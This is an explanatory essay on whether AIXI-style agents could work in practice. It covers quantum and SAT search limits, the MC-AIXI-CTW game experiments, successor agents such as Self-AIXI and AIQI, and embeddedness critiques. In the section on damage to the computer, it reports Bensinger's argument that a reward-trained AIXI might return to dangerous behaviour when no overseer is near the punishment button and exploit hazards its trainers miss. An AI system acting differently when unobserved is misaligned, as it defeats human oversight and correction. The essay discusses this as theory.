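A quantum computer can search an unstructured list faster than any ordinary computer. In 1996, Lov Grover showed that it can find one item among *N* with about √*N* evaluations, so a million candidates take fewer than a thousand. This at most doubles the length of plan, in bits, that a machine can search exhaustively. The sugar cube's 95 bits would become 190, and the universe's 399 would become 798, enough for 159 keystrokes or 10 seconds of arm movement. A year later, Charles Bennett and colleagues published a proof that no quantum method can do fundamentally better on an unstructured list.

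Doubling is also optimistic, because Grover's algorithm must run its steps one after another. If several quantum computers divide a list between them, the search time falls only with the square root of their number. Suppose the sugar cube consisted of a trillion quantum processors, each performing a billion operations per second. In a year, it could search all strings of about 150 bits, compared with 190 bits for a single processor that ran a trillion times as fast.

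Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, applied quantum methods to the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. One of their algorithms provides a quadratic speed-up, as Grover's does, and another is exponentially faster but gives a cruder approximation. They argue that an exponential speed-up without that loss of accuracy is unlikely, because computing the speed prior is related to counting the solutions of hard problems. The probabilities are also often so small that, without a very large number of trials, the error in an estimate can be bigger than the probability itself. They call the corresponding approach to approximating AIXI "AIXIq".

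### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems overturned one of the main assumptions about how hard exact search must be. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making each variable in a formula true or false so that every condition in the formula is satisfied. Each condition, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", has at most three variables. Planning in a known, predictable world can take this form, with some variables for the agent's actions and others for the resulting states.

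Trying every assignment of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, but computer scientists have long known faster methods. The best deterministic one takes about 2 to the power 0.41*n*, so it could solve a formula with 230 variables within the sugar cube's budget. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which such improvements have a limit. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, defines it as the claim that, for some constant *c* above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2*ᶜⁿ* steps. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

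The hypothesis is false. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation, and Anthropic published its own within hours. Internal models at both companies had found their algorithms on 16 October, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), and both proofs come with files for the proof checker Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

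$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis ruled out, but only slightly more slowly. If the logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden by the *O* is 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 970,000, compared with 409,000 for the older method. Under the same generous assumption, the new exponent becomes smaller than the older one only when the formula has about 2⁴⁷⁰ variables.

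The real constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves parts of Anthropic's method and estimates that it would begin to beat the best older algorithm on general 3-SAT at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. For any formula with fewer than 2^(10.9 billion) variables, OpenAI's main algorithm is itself an exhaustive search.

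The numbers are so large because Anthropic's algorithm needs many levels of recursion. It turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares some bits and each node has a table of values. It then rewrites the connections as a sum of simpler terms, merges groups of nodes, and applies the same procedure to the smaller network. Each level multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 0.71 but squares the number of nodes required. To beat older methods on general 3-SAT, the algorithm must reduce that exponent to around a ten-thousandth of its brute-force value. This takes about 27 levels, and squaring a number 27 times multiplies its number of digits by over 100 million.

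The method does better when a formula has only as many conditions as variables, but Majdoddin finds that even then the gain starts at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions. The universe's 2³⁹⁹ operations would not be enough to read such a formula. Better constants would not solve the problem either. Majdoddin proves that, within his model of the running time, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but its constants are also far too large.

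A practical version might still not help a planner. The arm's commands contribute only 80 bits per second, but the formula also needs variables for the simulation's intermediate states. If simulating one second of the world takes 10¹⁵ steps, the formula has at least that many variables, and even a greatly reduced exponent could be much larger than the 80 needed to search the commands directly. Both algorithms count solutions, which could help to average over random outcomes for a fixed plan. But planning under uncertainty alternates between averaging over outcomes and choosing actions, and neither algorithm is known to handle that.

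Some simpler search problems have not become easier either. Molter discusses the problem of choosing one item from each row of a *k*-by-*k* grid so that every pair of chosen items is compatible. With 32 rows there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible selections, as many as there are messages of 32 keystrokes. Nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to do substantially better in general than checking every selection. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The known ways of expressing that requirement add enough variables to cancel the gain.

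For most problems, the theory has changed little. Brunner and colleagues show that many earlier bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, this hypothesis rules out running times such as 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis, but it could also be false. Impagliazzo told AFP (The Standard, 2026) that there would be "no immediate consequences for almost all people", but that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. For practical planning, an algorithm with much smaller constants would matter more than the refutation itself.

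### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A worst-case limit is weak evidence of how hard typical cases are. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, says in comments quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that SAT is "solved all the time in practice", although no known method is much faster than trying every assignment in the worst case. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip and software designs, often with formulas that have very large numbers of variables. The solvers succeed because real designs are orderly, so one choice often settles many others. When a choice fails, the solver can rule out every assignment that repeats the mistake.

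Everyday tasks have the same kind of order. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a letter of English text carries roughly one bit once a reader knows what came before. At that rate, an 80-character message needs about 80 bits instead of 400. If a computer could list only plausible English, it could search all such messages within the sugar cube's limit for a year. A good writer narrows the choice much further by deciding on the point first, then the sentence, then the words. A robot can likewise choose where to grip a glass before calculating how to move each joint.

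Chess shows how much a computer can achieve without exhaustive search. Shannon estimated that there were at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, about the number of operations the universe could have performed. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining roughly 200 million positions per second, or about 35 bits of search in three minutes. It skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice and used rules of thumb to judge unfinished games.

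AIXItl's policies can use any of these methods, but AIXItl cannot detect a task's structure before finding a program that exploits it. To find that program, it must run every candidate of up to *l* bits, and *l* is at most 119 on the ultimate laptop.

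## How well do the AIXI approximations that have been built perform?

The AIXI approximations built so far play small games well, sometimes perfectly, but none has come close to matching people at practical work. Running on a 2010 workstation, the best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned simple mazes, a three-card version of poker and some of the skills needed for Pacman. It did this by giving up most of AIXI's generality. Large language models are far better at practical tasks, and some researchers, including Hutter, see their training as an approximation of universal prediction. But these models do not search through programs as AIXItl does.

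### How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts

AIXI averages over all programs and uses expectimax to plan, and neither is feasible. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced the average with context tree weighting, a data compression method, and replaced expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures.

Context tree weighting treats the history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. Suppose a lamp alternates between dark (0) and lit (1). A memoryless model counts all the zeros and ones together, while a one-bit model keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, each count gives the probability of another 1 as

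$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

If the lamp starts dark and then changes eight times, the memoryless model has counted four 0s and four 1s, so it predicts a 1 with probability 0.5. The one-bit model has counted four 1s and no 0s after a 0, so it predicts a 1 with probability 4.5/5, or 0.9.

Like AIXI, the algorithm averages over its models instead of choosing one. The two models start with equal weights, but the one-bit model gave the observed sequence 70 times the probability that the memoryless model did, so it now has 70 times the weight. Their combined prediction is therefore 0.89.

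Larger models look further back, and how far they look can depend on what the recent bits were. There are 458,330 such models that look back at most five bits. For 96 bits, the limit in several of the experiments, the number of models has more than 10²⁸ digits. The algorithm still computes the exact average, because the models share most of their parts. It stores them all in one branching tree, in which each node *n* stands for a particular run of recent bits and combines two probabilities:

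$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{count}}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first term covers the model that stops at this node and uses its counts, and the second covers all the models that look at least one bit further back. A new bit changes only one path through the tree, so updating the average over all those models takes about 100 small calculations, however long the history is.

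In return, the agent considers only environments in which the next observation depends, with fixed probabilities, on a limited number of recent bits. AIXI would quickly learn to predict the digits of π, because a very short program can print them, but context tree weighting would predict them no better than random noise. In the environments the agent does consider, the method's total squared error is guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of cycles.

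### How it plans

To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW simulates many possible futures, one at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Follow the tree of futures explored so far, choosing a promising action at each point and sampling the reply from the predictor.
2. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Continue from there with random actions until the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every action along the path.

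When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

The first step has to balance actions that have done well against actions that the search has hardly tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}$$

Here V̂ is the action's average total reward so far. Dividing it by the horizon *m* and by the range of possible rewards, β − α, puts it on a scale of 0 to 1. *T* counts the simulations that have reached this point, *Tₐ* counts those that chose this action, and *C* controls how much the search explores. If *C* is 1 and one action has a scaled average of 0.6 over 80 simulations, while another has 0.5 over 20, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98. The search therefore tries the second action next, despite its lower average.

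The search's estimates converge to those of expectimax as the number of simulations grows without limit, but even a few simulations can be useful where exhaustive planning is infeasible. MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 500 futures in the Pacman experiment, where each cycle had 2 bits of action and 24 bits of observation and reward. A full tree four cycles deep would take 104 bits of search, more than the molecular computer the size of a sugar cube could do in a year.

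The agent also doesn't explore the way AIXI does. In principle, its search can select an action for the information it would provide, but only if that information increases reward within the horizon, which was 2 to 12 cycles in these experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random much of the time at first, and less often as it gained experience.

### Mazes, tigers and poker

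The agent started each task without knowing the rules. After training, Veness and colleagues turned off the random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. For five of the tasks, the best possible average is simple to calculate or already known:

| Task | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
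| Corridor of 4 cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In the corridor and the grid, the agent is blind and has to reach a goal from a random starting cell. On the grid, where the goal is in the bottom right corner, the best policy alternates between moving right and moving down and takes 4.1 moves on average.

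In Tiger, one door hides gold, which adds 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, which subtracts 100. Listening subtracts 1 point and correctly reports which door is safe 85% of the time. The best policy is to listen until one door has two more reports in its favor than the other, then open it. The agent's score is slightly above the best possible average because of luck during the test.

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper for a certain win. The scissors rounds break even on average, and the paper wins add an average of one point every four rounds. The agent matches this score.

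Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack, but players can still gain by bluffing. The agent learned to play about as well as anyone can against an opponent with a perfect strategy.

Veness and colleagues also report near-optimal results for a larger maze, a harder version of Tiger, and noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Noughts and crosses took 500,000 cycles of training. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that the agent's main difficulty was learning not to play on an occupied square, which loses the game immediately.

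These experiments included no human players. A person who knew the rules could probably match the agent at most of these games within an hour. At ten seconds each, 5 million cycles of poker would take more than a year and a half without a break. This comparison is unfair to the agent because it had to learn the rules from strings of bits, but the researchers also chose the horizon, the amount of exploration and the number of bits the agent could look back separately for each task.

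Planning made little difference in most tasks. Veness and colleagues got almost the same results in those tasks when they replaced the tree search with a simpler method that tries each immediate action and then acts at random. But in the harder Tiger game, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The agent in that game can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up, so it has to plan several actions in order.

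### Pacman

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could see only the walls next to it and any food or ghosts in a direct line, and could smell food nearby. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its scores kept rising with more training and with more simulations. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version, and the experiment did not compare the agent with people.

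### Why more computing would not be enough

MC-AIXI-CTW is hard to scale up because its predictor gives priority to the most recent bits and its search has to try every available action.

Suppose the next reward copies the bit from 20 places back, and the 19 bits in between are random. The tree has to branch on all 19 before it reaches the bit that matters, so it splits its experience among 2²⁰ contexts, about a million, and has to learn the same rule separately in each. AIXI would need only a few dozen examples, because a program that copies the bit from 20 places back is very short.

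In Pacman, each cycle adds 26 bits to the history, so the 96-bit limit covers fewer than four cycles. Raising the limit takes only a little more computing but can require exponentially more experience. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. Even a planet-sized computer could not supply that experience, though some people have guessed that such a computer would make MC-AIXI-CTW superhuman.

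A better predictor can reduce the experience an agent needs. Veness and colleagues tested an earlier version of the agent that used a single context tree for all the bits, and it needed about a million cycles to master rock-paper-scissors. The later version, which has a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward, needed about 10,000.

The search has a similar weakness. At every point in the tree, it must try each action once before it tries any action twice. With the four actions in Pacman, 500 simulations can explore some depth. With a robot arm that has 256 possible commands, trying each command once would use about half of those simulations, and with the six-jointed arm's 2⁴⁸ commands, the search would never get past its first step. People avoid this problem by considering only a few sensible actions and by treating a familiar series of movements as one. Veness and colleagues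 tried something similar in a maze by training a predictor on the search's own choices and using it to replace the random actions in step 3. This noticeably improved the results.

### Learning to act without a search

Some later agents replace the search with learning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action and then behaved as usual. It takes the action with the highest estimate and adds it to the record of its behaviour, so it gradually learns to predict better choices.

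In the example of the box with two buttons and a lamp, Self-AIXI can choose the wrong button at first. With two presses left, AIXI valued starting with the right button at 0.35 and starting with the left at 0.30. A Self-AIXI that expected its last press to be random would value them at 0.26 and 0.29, so it would press left. Starting with the right button is better only if the agent will use what the lamp reveals. Once Self-AIXI has learned that it does use this information, its estimates match AIXI's. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work similarly, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

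Catt and colleagues compared approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI, both using context tree weighting. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two. They also proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof assumes that the agent's own policy is among those it considers and that its estimates behave well for actions it would not normally take. *A Model-Free Universal AI* calls some of the assumptions unjustified and shows that an agent that keeps taking occasional random actions can get close to the best possible performance with fewer of these assumptions.

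The same paper introduces AIQI, which predicts how much reward will follow each action instead of modeling the environment. It usually picks the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random. If it predicts the total reward over the next 12 cycles, for example, it can check each prediction only 12 cycles later. It therefore uses 12 predictors in rotation, so that each receives the result of its last prediction before making another.

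Kim and Lee, who designed AIQI, tested a version based on context tree weighting against MC-AIXI-CTW at rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. With the same limited computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three. It chooses each action much faster, so it completed 100,000 cycles to MC-AIXI-CTW's 10,000. To save time, Kim and Lee also cut MC-AIXI-CTW's search on the grid to 40 simulations per action. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three games optimally with far more computing. The experiment shows that learning can take less computing than search to choose good actions in small games, but AIQI still has context tree weighting's difficulty with older bits.

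Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI eventually performs almost as well as possible. The proof requires a predictor that can represent the consequences of AIQI's own behaviour, and that behaviour depends on the predictor. The known way to meet this requirement uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that no ordinary computer can run.

AIQI can also misjudge actions when it learns from a record of human life, because it predicts what happens when the people in the record carry on after an action, not what would happen if it carried on itself. Suppose a difficult job pays 1 if a worker completes every step correctly and nothing otherwise, while an easy job pays 1/3. If the workers in the record complete the difficult job only one time in six, AIQI learns that starting it is worth 1/6 and chooses the easy job, even if it could complete the difficult one every time. Kim and Lee use a similar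 example to prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another agent's behaviour in cases where AIXI would succeed.

### Building a better predictor

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) keeps the search but improves the predictor. Its context tree can branch on any logical statement about the history, instead of only on recent bits. For an agent that manages an epidemic, a statement might be "more than a tenth of the people tested this month were infected", which can summarise thousands of older bits.

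Averaging over a very large set of statements would take too long, so the method first discards those that don't help to predict rewards. It evaluates many random selections of statements and keeps the statements that are useful most often. It also adjusts for rare rewards, so that it doesn't discard a statement that predicts only a rare but important event. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large simulated contact networks and concluded that the results supported the method. They called it the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far, but said it was still an open question, 20 years after Hutter introduced AIXI, whether a good practical approximation was possible. People also have to supply the vocabulary for the statements, which a general learner would have to find for itself.

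Neural networks can learn useful patterns without such a vocabulary. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them on a universal Turing machine, and trained networks to predict the output. The networks included transformers, the design behind most large language models. Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on this output also predicted other kinds of sequences well. When trained on the kind of sequences that context tree weighting handles best, large networks predicted them about as well as possible. The tests used short sequences and did not require the networks to choose actions.

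### Are language models approximately universal predictors?

The proposal by Genewein and colleagues that training a language model approximates universal prediction rests on similar reasoning. Suppose that half the sequences in a training set come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time, with no labels to show which. After one head, the best prediction for another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after two heads it is 0.89. These are exactly the numbers that Bayesian averaging over the two coins gives, and a network trained to minimise its prediction error must approach them, without anyone programming the averaging into it.

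If random programs generated the training sequences instead of coins, the best possible predictions would be Solomonoff's, except that they would not account for programs too slow to generate data. The proposal is therefore true to the extent that the training data comes from a wide enough range of processes, training gets close to the lowest possible error, and the network can do enough computing for each prediction.

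Internet text meets the first condition only partly, because it gives the most weight to things that people write about often, while Solomonoff's prior gives the most weight to whatever has a short program. This may be an advantage for practical tasks, since a network trained on millions of letters and manuals starts with much better predictions about customers and machines than an untrained AIXI would. In effect, the training data replaces the choice of universal Turing machine with a choice that suits the human world.

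However, the network lacks Solomonoff's guarantee. His bound on total error holds because every computable process has some weight from the start. A trained network may give almost no weight to a process unlike anything in its training data, and no theorem limits how many mistakes it will then make. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for predicting how networks improve with more computing power are reliable only over a limited range, that improvement eventually levels off, and that simple versions of the rules sometimes fail.

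The proposal also covers only the prediction half of AIXI. A text predictor estimates what a person would write next, which may differ from what would earn the most reward. Developers turn language models into agents by training them further with rewards for success and by letting them reason in writing before they act. These methods can produce good plans, but they do not calculate expectimax, and a network trained on people's behaviour can still mispredict the effects of its own actions.

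### AI agents on paid work

AI agents built on such networks now do a considerable share of some practical work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Professionals still do better on most of these projects, but the gap has narrowed quickly. The index covers only work that can be done remotely on a computer, so it provides no evidence about robot arms.

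This progress shows that records of human work contain enough information for a learner to do many paid jobs, but not that a scaled-up AIXI search would work, because the networks succeed by avoiding that kind of search. A network with a billion 8-bit parameters has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Training can find a good one after perhaps a million adjustments, because each adjustment moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the error. AIXItl has no such guide, so even on Lloyd's ultimate laptop it could not search programs longer than 119 bits, and the trained network is tens of millions of times longer than that.

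## Would a machine running AIXI fail at some tasks even with enough computing power?

A machine running AIXI would fail at some tasks however fast it was, because AIXI is defined as an agent outside the world it acts on. The agent sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, but nothing that happens in the world can change how it chooses actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real computer is part of the world it acts on, so other agents can copy it or read its program, and heat or a falling object can damage it.

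For most everyday tasks this makes little difference, and ordinary precautions would prevent many of the failures. It matters most when a task depends on the agent's own computer or on other machines that run the same program.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wrote on the AGI mailing list that humans could easily get the maximum reward on a class of physically realisable problems that AIXI, as far as he could tell, could not solve even in principle. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, replied, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it".

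Yudkowsky required the task to be intuitively fair and to have important counterparts in the real world. He measured performance only by reward, so he could not make his case by arguing that AIXI would pursue the wrong goal. He was disputing the claim, which also appears in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, that apart from constant factors, AIXItl is provably as intelligent as any other program within its length limit.

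Shane Legg guessed that the task AIXItl would fail at would involve Gödel's theorem, with rewards for recognising true statements that a formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky answered that people judge such statements partly by induction from experience, which AIXItl can do too. Yudkowsky's own example was cooperating with an exact copy of oneself.

### Playing against a copy

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If the second player is an exact copy of the first, in an identical room, the two will make the same choice, so each will earn either 3 or 1. Yudkowsky argued that a person who understands this can cooperate and earn 3.

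In AIXI's formula, its own action is an input to the candidate programs, which then determine the other player's move. Suppose that the other player cooperates in half the programs, by weight, and defects in the rest. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. Defecting is worth more whatever the weights are, as long as the other player's move doesn't depend on AIXI's. AIXI therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each earns 1.

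AIXI cannot simulate a copy of itself, because its candidate programs are computable and AIXI is not. AIXItl has a similar problem, because it does about 2ˡ times as much computing as any one of its programs, where *l* is the maximum program length in bits. Even with a 20-bit limit, that is a factor of about a million.

However, an agent can cooperate with its copy without simulating it. A very short program can contain the rule that the other player always makes the same move as the agent. The rule is wrong about the cause, since the copy's move doesn't depend on the agent's, but it predicts every round correctly. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AIXItl might happen to find a false hypothesis of this kind and keep using it.

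This gives AIXI a good chance when the game is repeated. Suppose that both copies have always defected and *n* rounds remain. If AIXI continues to defect, it earns *n*. If it tries cooperating, it earns 3*n* if the mirror rule is right and *n* − 1 if the other player always defects. The experiment is worthwhile if the mirror rule's share of the weight is more than

$$\frac{1}{2n+1}$$

The share must exceed a third with one round left, but half a per cent is enough with 100 left. The copies have identical histories, so they would try cooperation in the same round and find that it worked. The challenge is therefore more convincing for a single round, or for cooperation that requires more than matching moves. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to do worse than people at some complex cooperative problems, but said he had not proved it.

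Many game theorists would deny that AIXI makes a mistake even in a single round. Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky (2003) quotes in *Re: Status of Superrationality*, believed that game theorists generally agree that cooperating is irrational even when it leads to a higher payoff. AIXI could therefore be reasoning correctly and still do badly on the challenge, which is judged only by score.

Another critic objected to grading minds on a hand-picked set of games. Orseau and Ring (2012) give a formal reason for caution in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. An environment that contains an agent's program can penalise that agent alone, so no agent can be the best in every environment. The game against a copy is fairer because it copies every player and applies the same payoffs to all of them.

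### Damage to the computer

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) extends Yudkowsky's criticism in a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. In one example, AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer.

The trouble comes from the alternating maxima in AIXI's formula. In every future it considers, AIXI assumes it will keep choosing the best action at each step until the horizon. The candidate programs cannot contradict this assumption, because they determine only the observations and rewards.

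Suppose AIXI controls a robot that earns 1 point per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. It can earn 5 extra points by unplugging a noisy fan that cools its processor. Without the fan, the processor will overheat and choose actions at random, which will earn nothing. AIXI values unplugging the fan at 1,005 points because it assumes its later choices will still be good, but the true value is 5 points.

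Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reads the state of AIXI's transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still expect to calculate all its future actions correctly. AIXI would treat a reading that showed a failing processor as one more observation about the outside world.

Bensinger also argues that AIXI would underestimate the chance that its rewards will end for good. For any program that reproduces AIXI's history and then outputs zeros forever, a simpler one reproduces the history and carries on. This argument is weaker, because AIXI can avoid the anvil without thinking that death is likely. If dropping it earns 5 extra points and puts 1,000 at risk, AIXI refrains when programs in which the rewards stop have more than half a per cent of the weight. Such a program could have enough weight even if it were 7 bits longer than the one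 that carries on.

An AIXI that had learned nothing about computers would probably need more than 7 bits to describe what the anvil does. But one that had learned a detailed physical model of its camera and wiring might need no extra bits, because that model would already predict that a crushed camera sends no picture and that a motor won't move if its wire is cut.

### What experience can teach

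Xia argues that AIXI could learn how its hardware works if its trainers made many small, barely safe changes to that hardware, such as using a magnet to slow one of its arms. This is plausible for sensors, limbs and power supplies. If a loose cable stops its arm for a minute, AIXI sees that its commands have no effect and that its rewards fall, so it has a reason to protect the cable.

A human trainer could also lower the reward whenever AIXI approached something dangerous, as Xia proposes. Bensinger sees three weaknesses. AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, so it might ignore a hazard it expected them to miss. It might accept a small punishment at the edge of a cliff to find out whether a large reward was at the bottom. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and go back to the cliff when nobody was there.

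An agent whose first mistake would be fatal has to learn from what happens to others. One of Bensinger's readers suggested putting several AIXItl machines in a room, letting them read each other's observations, and dropping an anvil on one. The survivors would receive garbage from the broken machine and could infer that an anvil would do the same to them. Another reader objected that the survivors' own observations would continue, so they would have seen only an unusual input. The first reader seems right about damage to sensors. If the machines look and behave alike, the simplest program that reproduces the observations probably applies the same physical rules to all of them.

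People depend on others in a similar way. Bensinger points out that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, but a parent replied that without precautions and supervision, their own children would have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake long ago.

Experience helps much less when the damage affects how the agent chooses. Suppose the robot's processor overheats for a minute and then recovers, leaving a record of random actions and low rewards. AIXI's candidate programs take the actions as given and don't have to predict them. A program that already predicts that dropping a box earns nothing fully accounts for the low rewards, and adding a rule that connects them to the heat would only make it longer. AIXI therefore treats the episode as a series of bad actions and expects to choose better ones the next time its processor overheats, whereas a person who makes mistakes after a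 sleepless night can learn to get enough sleep.

Bensinger notes that punishing AIXI for tampering with its memories teaches it little if the tampering makes it forget the punishment. Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, the best behaviour is sometimes truly random. AIXI always takes the action with the highest calculated value, so it has no reason to randomise.

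### Tasks that involve the agent's own program

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, designed a game that AIXItl can never win. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect each other's programs. The player's robot carries cargo worth $1 and meets a robot called Omega, whose cargo is worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of the player's robot contain a simple program that is certain to drop the cargo on the next turn. A short, hand-written program gets the $100, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls only its output register and cannot rewrite the registers that hold its own program.

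In a second game, the robot can exploit Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up its computer. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate. A cautious Omega defects if it detects heat, which leaves each with 1. A sensible player would keep its computer cool and cooperate. AIXItl runs all its programs in every cycle, so it cannot pause to let the computer cool.

A reader of Soares's work proposed getting around the first game by letting AIXItl output whole programs as its actions. The machine would save a backup of AIXItl, run the chosen program, and restore AIXItl. The program could fill the registers as Omega requires, and if it ran long enough, it could also give the computer time to cool. AIXItl would not understand that the machine had suspended it, but it could learn which programs earned the most. The method works only while the backup is safe, and AIXItl wouldn't know to protect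 it.

### Theories that put the agent inside the world

Orseau and Ring change AIXI's definition in stages. They first let the agent replace its own program, then let the environment alter the replacement, and finally let the environment do all the agent's computing. In the last version, the value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

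Here π*ₜ* is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, and ρ is the estimated probability of that content given what came before. The utility *u* measures how good the history is, and γ*ₜ* is the weight given to time *t*.

This formula involves only one choice, the first program π₁, whereas AIXI's formula takes a maximum at each step. The designers select π₁ from all programs up to a certain length. The world then runs it, so the possible futures include the overheated processor and the bad actions that follow. If ρ described the processor accurately, the best first program would leave the fan plugged in.

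Exhaustive search for that program would be as impractical as it is for AIXItl. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the definition seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

MIRI researchers took another approach with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers queries about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if that program queries the oracle itself. This could lead to a contradiction, because a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then output the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such queries at random, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

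With such an oracle, AIXI can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle in the limit. But the agent still needs unlimited computation. Correctly predicting the copy's move also wouldn't by itself make AIXI cooperate in a single round, because defecting earns more reward whichever move the copy makes.

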